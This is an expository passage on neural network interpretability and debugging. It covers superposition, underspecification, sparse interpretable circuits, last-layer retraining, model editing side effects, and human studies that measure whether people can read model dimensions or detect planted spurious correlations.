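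The scheme makes errors when events coincide. If the laptop is close and the mug is tilting, the embedding is (0.5, 0.866) and both events register at half strength. If all three events happen, the arrows cancel and none of them registers. But if each event occurs independently in 5% of scenes, two or more coincide in fewer than 1% of them, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare errors.

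The owner can't tell from the numbers alone what is happening. A value of −0.5 on dimension 1 could mean a tilting mug or a hand, and zero could mean that nothing is happening or that everything is happening at once. Dimension 1 is polysemantic, which means it responds to several unrelated features. In a language model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and people's names.

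Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct a list of artificial features, and the networks learned arrangements like the triangle. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features occurred. When all of them were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

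For a network without the ReLU, they describe the training loss as a balance between two terms:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\bigl(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

$W_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The first term is the loss from leaving features out, and the second is the loss from overlap between arrows. With three equally important features, the triangle has a loss of 1.5. Shortening its arrows reduces the loss to 1 at best, but dropping a feature also gives a loss of 1, so a linear network gains nothing from superposition. Adding the ReLU makes the triangle's negative overlaps harmless whenever only one feature is active, and the loss falls to zero.

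The alignment measure of Bobu and colleagues permits only linear translation, so it misses this difference. If exactly one of the three events happens at a time, the measure would give the triangle, which encodes all three events, the same score as an embedding that stores nothing about hands. The best linear translation leaves the same total error in both cases.

Correlated features cause a different problem. When two features $a$ and $b$ tended to occur together and there was room for only one, the networks of Elhage and colleagues stored $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and discarded $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. For distance and tilt, that would mean keeping $z_1$ and discarding $z_2$. No later analysis of the embedding could separate distance from tilt, because the information needed to do so would be gone.

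Polysemantic neurons are easy to find in real networks, but they are weak evidence of superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns against inferring one from the other. In the rotated axes, for example, $z_1$ responds to two features even though there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a proof by Lecomte and others that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. A rotation can be reversed with the right extra information, but separating superposed features requires more directions than there are dimensions. Sparse autoencoders try to find these directions, though their results vary with the random seed.

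### Why some neurons are readable anyway

Researchers have found many neurons with a clear meaning, such as curve detectors in image classifiers. This would be very unlikely if the choice of axes were completely arbitrary.

The choice of axes is not completely arbitrary, because many layers apply a function such as ReLU to each dimension separately. Suppose a mug has $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and its rotated coordinates are 0.707 and −0.707. ReLU changes the negative one to zero, and converting back gives $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.5$, whereas ReLU would have left the original coordinates unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call axes that matter in this way a privileged basis. The rotation argument applies in full to layers without a privileged basis, such as word embeddings and the residual stream of a language model, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its results.

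A privileged basis makes readable neurons more likely but does not guarantee them. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron represented one feature. When each feature was active one time in ten, a few neurons were polysemantic, meaning they represented several features. When each was active one time in a thousand, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. Between these extremes, the same network contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, and the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons.

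Zhou and Klindt give exact conditions under which every neuron is readable. They prove that an optimal classifier with enough neurons recovers the factors that matter for its task up to a linear map. This map can include any rotation, so a neuron may still mix several factors. Each neuron matches exactly one factor if there are as many neurons as factors, factors and neuron activations are never negative, training favours low activity, and the factors meet certain conditions on their distribution within each class. In simulations with ten random seeds, networks with a ReLU output and suitable data slowly converged to one factor per neuron. Networks without the ReLU recovered the factors just as well but kept them mixed. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, sped up the separation considerably.

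These conditions are demanding. Nobody knows the number of factors in a real scene, and the proof does not cover factors that can be negative, such as a tilt that can go left or right. Zhou and Klindt show that even linear recovery generally fails when there are too few neurons.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights, can also make training depend on the axes. Plain gradient descent treats all directions alike, so rotating the starting weights of a linear layer rotates the result. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a separate step size for every weight, so its path does depend on the axes. But this gives no reason why the axes should line up with distance or tilt.

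There is some evidence that readable neurons reflect something real in the data. Zhou and Klindt scored the neurons of four image models for readability and looked for the closest match to each neuron in the other models. More readable neurons had closer matches in all twelve comparisons. The pattern was weaker in language models and not statistically significant in recordings from two macaques.

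A neuron that looks readable can still be misread. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest responses nearly all come from its main feature, but its weaker responses can come from any of its features. Someone who names the neuron from its strongest responses alone will choose a sensible name but misread many of its ordinary values.

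## Whether overparameterisation makes a model hard to debug

An argument for the claim by Bobu and colleagues that overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need, are hard to debug could use five premises:

1. Many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well.
2. The training error is near zero for all of them, so it does not reveal the fault.
3. Inspecting the parameters does not show which function the network has learned.
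4. The fault involves many parameters at once.
5. A change that repairs one case alters other cases unpredictably.

Spare parameters are a good reason to believe the first premise. Whether the other premises are true depends on how engineers test the network, how its computation is organised and how engineers repair it.

### Many settings fit the same data

Suppose a robot computes the penalty for a path as $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is closeness to the laptop and $x_2$ is closeness to the middle of the desk. The laptop stayed in the middle of the desk throughout training, so the two inputs were always equal. The correct penalty was that same value, such as 3 for the input (3, 3). The weights therefore fit the training data perfectly as long as $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, which is true of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4). If the owner then moves the laptop, a path can come close to the laptop but not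 to the middle of the desk. For the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, the three pairs of weights predict penalties of 1, 0 and 5.

Adding more examples with the laptop in the middle would not narrow down the weights, however many were added, but a single example with the laptop elsewhere would. For instance, a penalty of 1 for the input (1, 0) would leave (1, 0) as the only possible weights.

Without that example, the starting weights determine the final weights. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and training that starts from (4.5, −4.5) ends at (5, −4).

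D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the model did not train on. They argue that a learning problem is inherently underspecified when the model has more parameters than data points. They illustrate the consequences by analysing a very wide network with a random first layer. Two networks with different random draws of that layer had the same error on ordinary test data but computed almost unrelated functions. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error and hardly affected the other network's.

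The simpler examples from D'Amour and colleagues show that a model can be underspecified with very few parameters. A standard epidemic model has two, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that difference, however many there are. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 15%. In the researchers' simulations, models that fitted the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

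They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants form clusters that nearly always occur together, so each model used a different set of variants, one from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied much more on non-British participants. Performance in the two groups was only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

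For deep networks, the researchers varied only small choices such as the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, all scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the standard test doesn't cover. They report that the stress test results depended on these arbitrary choices in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language and health records.

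An engineer might respond by training many copies of the model from different random seeds and keeping the best. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests this for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input cannot change the prediction. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

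The first premise is therefore well supported, but it can overstate the ambiguity. Two networks that differ only by a rotation of their axes have different parameters but give the same output for every input, so choosing one over the other can't cause or fix a failure. The ambiguity affects behaviour only when parameter settings give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs.

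Having many good models can also be an advantage. The statistician Leo Breiman called this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, and D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, stresses that equally accurate models may process the data in substantially different ways. Some of these may be easy to follow. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), datasets with many good models are also more likely to have one that is both simple and accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) claims that very sparse models do about as well as complicated black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. In such cases an engineer could look for a readable model among the many that fit. This result helps the owner of the mug less, because the columns of a table usually have names already, while a robot's camera image has no column for the laptop.

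### What the training error hides

The second premise is correct that a low training error cannot distinguish between models that all have it. The same problem can occur when the error is not near zero. The fifty ResNet-50 models each got about 24% of the test images wrong, so that measure could not distinguish between them either. Held-out data from the same source have the same weakness, because the laptop is in the middle of the desk in those data too.

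A model with low error can still have either of two problems. In the robot example, the data give no basis for choosing between the laptop and the middle of the desk. In other cases, the wrong choice lowers the error, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink carried information about the doctor's judgement that the image alone may have lacked, so a model that ignored it would have had a higher error.

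Retraining with a new seed can help distinguish these problems. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a structural defect should appear in every model trained the same way. If a fault appears with some seeds but not others, the training data probably didn't determine which solution the model learned. If it appears every time, it may have helped the model fit the data, although some networks also learn the simplest available cue in every run.

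The main objection to the second premise is that engineers have other tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds:

- A stratified evaluation scores subgroups separately, such as desks with the laptop on the left and desks with the laptop on the right.
- A shifted evaluation uses data from a different source, such as another office.
- A contrastive evaluation changes one thing in a single input, such as the position of the laptop, and compares the outputs.

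In the two-weight model, raising $x_1$ by 1 and leaving $x_2$ alone changes the penalty by exactly $w_1$, so two contrastive tests reveal the whole function. No short series of tests can do this for a deep network. But designing a test of whether the robot responds to the laptop takes about as much work for a model with a billion parameters as for one with two. It is harder to think of testing the laptop in the first place.

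### Reading the parameters

Anyone can see from the weights (5, −4) that something is wrong, because a robot should not be rewarded for approaching the middle of the desk. The third premise is therefore false for some overparameterised models, though it is close to true for large dense networks, where nearly every weight is nonzero.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how often a single weight has a short description. They removed one weight at a time from a language model and collected the passages where its predictions changed most. A second language model then wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as one that picks out verbs of speech. To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. Restoring the weight had to recover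 at least three quarters of the lost performance in the first test and at most one quarter in the second. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and meet these criteria on ten fresh samples.

In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 12.0% of the weights passed on the text the second model had used to write the rules, but only 0.4% passed on new text.

The same study also tested weight-sparse models, in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. In a comparison of a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Both models have the same number of weights, counting zeros, so the parameter count cannot explain the difference. In another sparse model, 15.0% of the nonzero weights passed. Most nonzero weights in all three models still lack a description, and the rules state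 when a weight matters but don't explain what it computes.

The model with the 15.0% result comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit is a set of neurons and other small components, and the connections between them. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

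The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also predicted a failure by reading a circuit. In another task, the model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, so the model would treat a nested list as a flat one. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers had therefore diagnosed a fault from the model's internals, which would be impossible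 if the third premise were true.

Gao and colleagues found that adding parameters can make a model easier to read. When they kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and increased the total number of parameters, the model became more capable and its circuits became smaller. The larger model has more places to put each connection, so each neuron needs fewer connections. The parameter count of a sparse model is also ambiguous, since most of its parameters end up as zeros.

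Today's large models are still hard to read. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They chose three circuits that looked simple and traced them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per circuit. In harder tasks, some concepts remained spread across several components. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned mappings between the two. They then used a component of the sparse model to change which quotation mark the dense model produced. They call these results preliminary.

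### Whether the fault is in one place

The best-known evidence against the fourth premise comes from Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern. Classifiers learn to use the background and often misclassify waterbirds that appear over land.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether such a classifier had also learned what the birds look like. They trained one on images with no exceptions to the pattern. On ordinary test images, its accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight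 to the background.

Their repair keeps every layer except the last. They discard the last layer, which turns the embedding into class scores, and train a new one on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background is equally common. For Waterbirds, this replaces about 4,000 of more than 20 million parameters. They used the same method on photographs of faces (CelebA), pairs of sentences (MultiNLI) and online comments (CivilComments):

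| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender, when predicting hair colour | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

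Performance on the worst group improved on all four datasets, and by a lot on three of them. The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the misleading cue usually works. The method didn't require anyone to know what any dimension of the embedding meant, but someone had to diagnose the fault first. They needed to know that the background was the problem to assemble the balanced set.

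Retraining only the last layer also has limits. In one experiment, the training images had a handwritten digit at the top and a car or truck at the bottom, and the digit always predicted the vehicle. The network's embedding then contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to identify it well. Image classifiers also tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. Retraining the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, but training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so some of the problem was evidently in the earlier layers.

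*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) revises the earlier explanation for the method's success, attributing it mainly to the better balance of the new data. The improvement disappeared when those data had the same imbalance as the training set, which suggests that the last layer is just a convenient place to make the repair. The experiments did not support the paper's initial hypothesis that training pulls the examples of each class towards the class average in the embedding, which the common groups dominate, and that fresh data undo the damage.

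*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) questions whether the last layer is the right one to build a classifier on. Earlier layers were often far more useful when the data changed. Classifiers built on them were often competitive with retraining the last layer, even when only the retraining used data from the new setting.

The relation between finding a fault and fixing it is stranger for the facts stored in language models. Model editing changes a stored fact by rewriting some of the weights. ROME, one such method, rewrites a single matrix in a layer chosen with the help of causal tracing, which is meant to locate where the model stores the fact. For example, given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then copies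 the original values back into a few layers at a time and notes which layers restore the answer.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better at the layer where tracing finds the fact. It used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual target of the editing method ROME, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

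This finding partly supports the fourth premise, since a researcher who has traced a fact still doesn't know where to edit it. But ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the probability of the new answer at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Changing one matrix could override a fact that tracing placed elsewhere, so a successful edit is poor evidence that anyone has found the cause. Spread-out storage is therefore a bigger problem for diagnosis than for changing the output.

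### Side effects of a repair

The two-weight model shows how correcting one prediction can make another wrong. Suppose training has produced the weights (5, −4), and the owner reports that the penalty for the input (1, 0) should be 1, not 5. An algorithm that uses only this example changes only $w_1$, because $x_2$ is zero. The resulting weights, (1, −4), give the correct penalty for (1, 0), but the model now predicts −3 for the input (1, 1), where it used to predict the correct value of 1.

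The spare weight also makes it possible to fix the new case without breaking the old data. The algorithm can lower $w_1$ by 4 and raise $w_2$ by 4, which keeps their sum at 1 and gives (1, 0), so both cases are correct. A model with a single weight, $w(x_1 + x_2)$, can't fit both, because the old data requires $w = 0.5$ and the new case requires $w = 1$. At least in this example, the model can be repaired because it has more parameters than the old data required.

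The damage from the careless repair was also predictable. If a model's output is a weighted sum of an embedding, one training step on example $i$ changes the output for example $j$ by

$$\Delta f_j = -\eta\, e_i\,(h_i \cdot h_j),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the two embeddings, $e_i$ is the error on example $i$ and $\eta$ is the step size. Here the embeddings are (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose product is 1, the error is 4, and a step size of 1 gives a change of −4. That takes the old prediction from 1 to −3. Cases with similar embeddings change together, and cases at right angles do not affect each other.

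Something similar happens in large language models. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) study edits that affect unrelated subjects, so that changing a political fact may alter a prediction about music. Before any edit, they compare the embeddings of two facts in one middle layer using the cosine, which is the product above divided by the lengths of the two embeddings. Across three models and five editing methods, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the later side effect. A score based on full gradients did clearly worse. The researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of side effects, which may make the correlation look stronger than it would for arbitrary pairs. The score predicts how much an answer will shift, so an engineer would still have to check whether the shift makes it wrong.

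Attempts to delete knowledge have a similar pattern. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods of removing dangerous biological knowledge from a language model by asking the model questions on topics at increasing distances from the target. Removing virology, for instance, may damage what a model knows about allergies. All eight methods did the most harm close to the target and less harm further away. This decline was nearly identical in four base models, one of which, Yi-34B, has almost five times as many parameters as the two smallest. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the side effects depend more on the deletion method than on the model. If the number of parameters were the main cause, the largest model's results should have differed clearly from the others.

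So the fifth premise is right that repairs have side effects, but "unpredictably" is too strong, because an engineer can estimate which cases are at risk, include them in the repair and test them afterwards.

### Four properties that the argument runs together

A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, whatever its size. The two-weight robot is overparameterised because one weight would have fitted its data, whereas a model with a billion parameters is not if it needs all of them to fit its data.

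A model is opaque when people cannot follow its calculation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) counts a model as a black box if it is proprietary or too complicated for a person to understand. It gives the example of Google, which replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018. Users could not inspect even a formula with two weights if a company kept it secret. Rudin recommends designing models from the outset so that people can follow them, and that advice sets no limit on the number of parameters. But a model that people can follow may still be underspecified, like the linear models of eye pressure. An expert can read every weight in those models without learning which variant causes the condition.

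Entanglement means that several features share the same parameters or dimensions, so that changing one also changes the others. It can occur even in small networks, such as the 40-neuron ones Elhage and colleagues studied. A huge network with a concept bottleneck can base all its predictions on ten named features. A user could then read and change the values of those features, even if nobody could read the parameters that produce them.

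Overparameterised models are therefore not inherently hard to debug, but they can be when the training data are consistent with several behaviours. An engineer then cannot tell from the training error or an ordinary test which behaviour the model has learned, and can rarely tell from the weights if the model is also dense and entangled. The engineer has to find inputs on which the possible behaviours differ, and any repair based on one of those inputs must not break cases that already worked.

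Spare parameters make the first of these conditions more likely, but removing them may not make the model easier to debug. An engineer who reduced the robot's model to one weight might keep the weight on the middle of the desk. The model would still fit all the training data, but no later correction could teach it to avoid the laptop.

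## How to test whether people can read a dimension

A designer who calls a dimension readable is claiming that other people can read it, and testing that claim requires giving those people a task. Researchers have used several tasks, from naming a dimension to finding a fault that an experimenter has planted in a model, and people who do well at one can do badly at another.

### Names and intruders

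The simplest test is to show people some inputs on which a dimension has a high value and ask them to name the dimension. If several people working alone choose the same name, they have probably seen the same pattern. But a name that fits the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, as with the neurons that Elhage and colleagues studied. People can also recognise a pattern they have no word for.

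The intrusion test does not require anyone to name the dimension. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which describe a collection of documents by a set of topics and give each word a probability under each topic. Mayhew (2013) describes the steps in lecture slides on the paper. The experimenter takes the five most probable words of a topic, adds a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another, shuffles the six and asks a crowd worker which one does not belong. If the words are flour, oven, butter, goalkeeper, yeast and dough, the worker can easily pick out goalkeeper. If the topic's words have no clear connection, workers can only guess, and about one guess in six will be right.

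Chang and colleagues found that topic models that predicted unseen text better could have less meaningful topics. Even when a model fits the data well, we therefore still need to ask people whether they can read its dimensions.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the test to the vectors that sparse autoencoders produce. For each entry, they drew four short passages in which it was active, all at a similar strength, and one intruder in which it was not. They highlighted the active words in the four passages and some random words in the intruder. Across 56 entries from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A third of the entries scored above 80% and one in seven below 30%. The judges were the researchers themselves, so an ordinary user might do worse.

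To read an entry, a person needs to know what its values mean as well as what it responds to. In another version of the test, the entry was active in all five passages and the intruder differed only in strength. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a weak intruder among the strongest passages 51% of the time, but found a strong intruder among weak passages only about 13% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing. Similarly, the mug's owner might recognise that a dimension concerns the laptop without knowing whether a value of 0.9 means that the mug is too close.

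The intrusion test also doesn't show how the model uses an entry. A harder test would replace the entries' true values with values that a person or a second model predicts, then check whether the first model still works. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, asked people to use the dimensions. Their task requires a generative model, which turns a short list of numbers into an image or a curve. It works as follows:

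1. The software picks two lists of numbers and generates an image from each. The second image is the target.
2. The participant sees both images, with a slider for each number behind the first one. (A number that can take only a few values has buttons instead.)
3. Moving a slider changes the first image immediately, and a percentage shows how well it now agrees with the target.
4. The participant has to reach 90% agreement for simple shapes and curves, or 75% for handwritten digits.
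5. Anyone who has tried for 30 seconds, or 45 for digits, may skip to the next question.

The software records every movement. The researchers use this record to calculate the share of questions solved, the time taken, the distance the sliders travelled and the error accumulated along the way. Participants also rate the difficulty from 1 to 7.

Two of the datasets were artificial, so their true factors were known. One contained shapes that varied in type, size, rotation and position, and the other contained curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. Ross and colleagues compared three models with five sliders each. The first used the true factors as its sliders. The second was an ordinary autoencoder, which learns only to compress and reconstruct, and the third was a variational autoencoder. They recruited 90 crowd workers, 15 for each combination of dataset and task, including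 two baseline tasks. Each worker tried all three models. Three students also did a think-aloud pilot.

The interactive reconstruction results appear below with two automatic disentanglement scores, DCI and MIG. Both measure how closely the dimensions match the true factors, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Dataset | Model | DCI | MIG | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
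| Shapes | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| Shapes | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Curves | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% |

The automatic scores ranked the models in the same order as the workers did, but they are less good at showing how hard a model is to use. The variational autoencoder had the same DCI on both datasets, but workers found it about as easy as the true factors on curves and nearly as hard as the ordinary autoencoder on shapes. A student in the pilot noticed that two of the sliders for shapes moved the object diagonally. The axes were rotated, like those for distance and tilt, so every horizontal move needed both sliders. Even with the true factors, workers failed a quarter of the questions about shapes.

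One baseline task gave a misleading result. Workers saw an image and used groups of example images to judge whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. On curves, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors, which wrongly suggests that the tangled model is more readable. The students' comments showed that they had matched pictures by eye and ignored what the dimension meant, which was easy when the autoencoder's examples all looked alike. Some true factors were also hard to judge by eye, since a wave shifted by almost a full cycle looks like one that hasn't moved. The intrusion test may have the same weakness, because a judge can pick out the odd passage by its appearance.

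Nobody knows the true factors for handwritten digits, so DCI and MIG can't be computed. Ross and colleagues had 105 crowd workers each try one of seven models, with 15 workers per model. With five dimensions, workers solved 38% of the questions using the autoencoder and 40% using the variational one. They solved 62% with a version trained to make its dimensions independent, and 73% with a version that also learned from digit labels. The gap between the autoencoder and the labelled version is probably an underestimate, because Ross and colleagues dropped workers who solved nothing. With ten dimensions, they kept only 42% of the workers who tried the autoencoder, against 88% for the labelled model.

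Ten more students tried three of these models while thinking aloud, and were free to write a label beside each slider. On average, a fifth of the students could label an autoencoder slider, while all ten could label at least one slider in each of the other two models. They labelled the digit control in the labelled model "number", "class" and "digit". In the model with independent dimensions, one student labelled a slider "thickness" and another labelled the same slider "closedness".

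A participant can solve a question without understanding what the dimensions mean. With the autoencoder, students tended to give up on meanings and push each slider until the percentage stopped rising. One said they could hold a conversation while doing this. When the labelled model had ten dimensions instead of five, crowd workers did almost as well (71% against 73%), but students' rating of their own understanding fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues therefore also look at how directly people reach the target and whether they improve with practice. People improved most consistently with the readable models.

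The method's main limit is that it requires a generator. The coffee robot's network only turns camera images into numbers, so its owner would have no generated image to watch as she moved a slider. Ross and colleagues leave such embeddings to future work, and they suspect that a hundred dimensions would be too many for anyone's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

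Another common test is to have people predict a model's output. Someone who can do this understands the model in at least one useful sense and seems likely to notice its mistakes too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested that assumption in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers.

The workers estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The conditions differed only in whether the model used two features or all eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden. In the first experiment, 1,250 workers practised on ten apartments, with a comparison group that had no model. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the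 price themselves.

Workers who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its output best. They needed to know only that it added \$350,000 per bathroom and \$1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. No learned embedding is likely to be this readable. Yet on ordinary apartments, these workers followed the model no more closely than workers who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although following it would have improved their estimates.

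The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, a combination chosen to make the predicted price far too high. The two extra bathrooms added \$700,000 to the prediction. Workers who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than workers who could not. The second experiment repeated the test with 750 new workers and prices scaled down to typical American levels, and had the same result.

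In the third experiment, 1,000 workers wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 workers, except among those who saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this well, but the third is weaker evidence because it also changed which earlier estimate people had in front of them.

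These workers were lay people using one simple model, and their job was to price apartments, not to repair the model. The researchers did something close to debugging when they used the visible weights to see how much a bathroom added to the model's price, then designed an apartment to exploit that weight. So the weights helped people who were looking for a fault, but they hindered those who were busy with another task, as the coffee robot's owner usually will be.

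### Finding a planted fault

A more direct way to test debugging is to give people a model with a known fault without telling them what the fault is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

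They then checked that the model had learned the false cue by adding it to images that the model placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the altered class. They called a model faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

Two hundred people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Fifty-one of them were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Some saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

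- A heat map marks the pixels that most affect the prediction.
- A list of influential training images contains those that most affected how the model treats the test image.
- A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears. The software finds the direction in the embedding that separates images with the concept from other images, then measures how the class score changes along it.

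Only one group of participants was told that the model might rely on a spurious cue. Their median ratings of the faulty model were:

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept score | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a change that Adebayo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. But people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their lower rating is weak evidence that they noticed the fault. People who saw heat maps or concept scores still gave the sound model a 4, which suggests they were somewhat suspicious of the faulty one, though a 3 doesn't show that they had identified the fault.

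Separate measurements of the explanations help explain these ratings. The heat maps did not reveal that a model relied on hospital tags unless the test image had one, and then they often highlighted the tag even when the model was sound. On hand X-rays with a tag, the heat maps' similarity to the correct answer ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, but for the blurred background it was at most 0.21. Concept scores produced fewer false alarms, but they also did not detect the blur, even when the researchers tested for it by name.

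*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations after all. It proposes a score for comparing how well explanation methods of every type do this. Such a score can show that an explanation contains evidence of a fault, but not whether a person would notice it.

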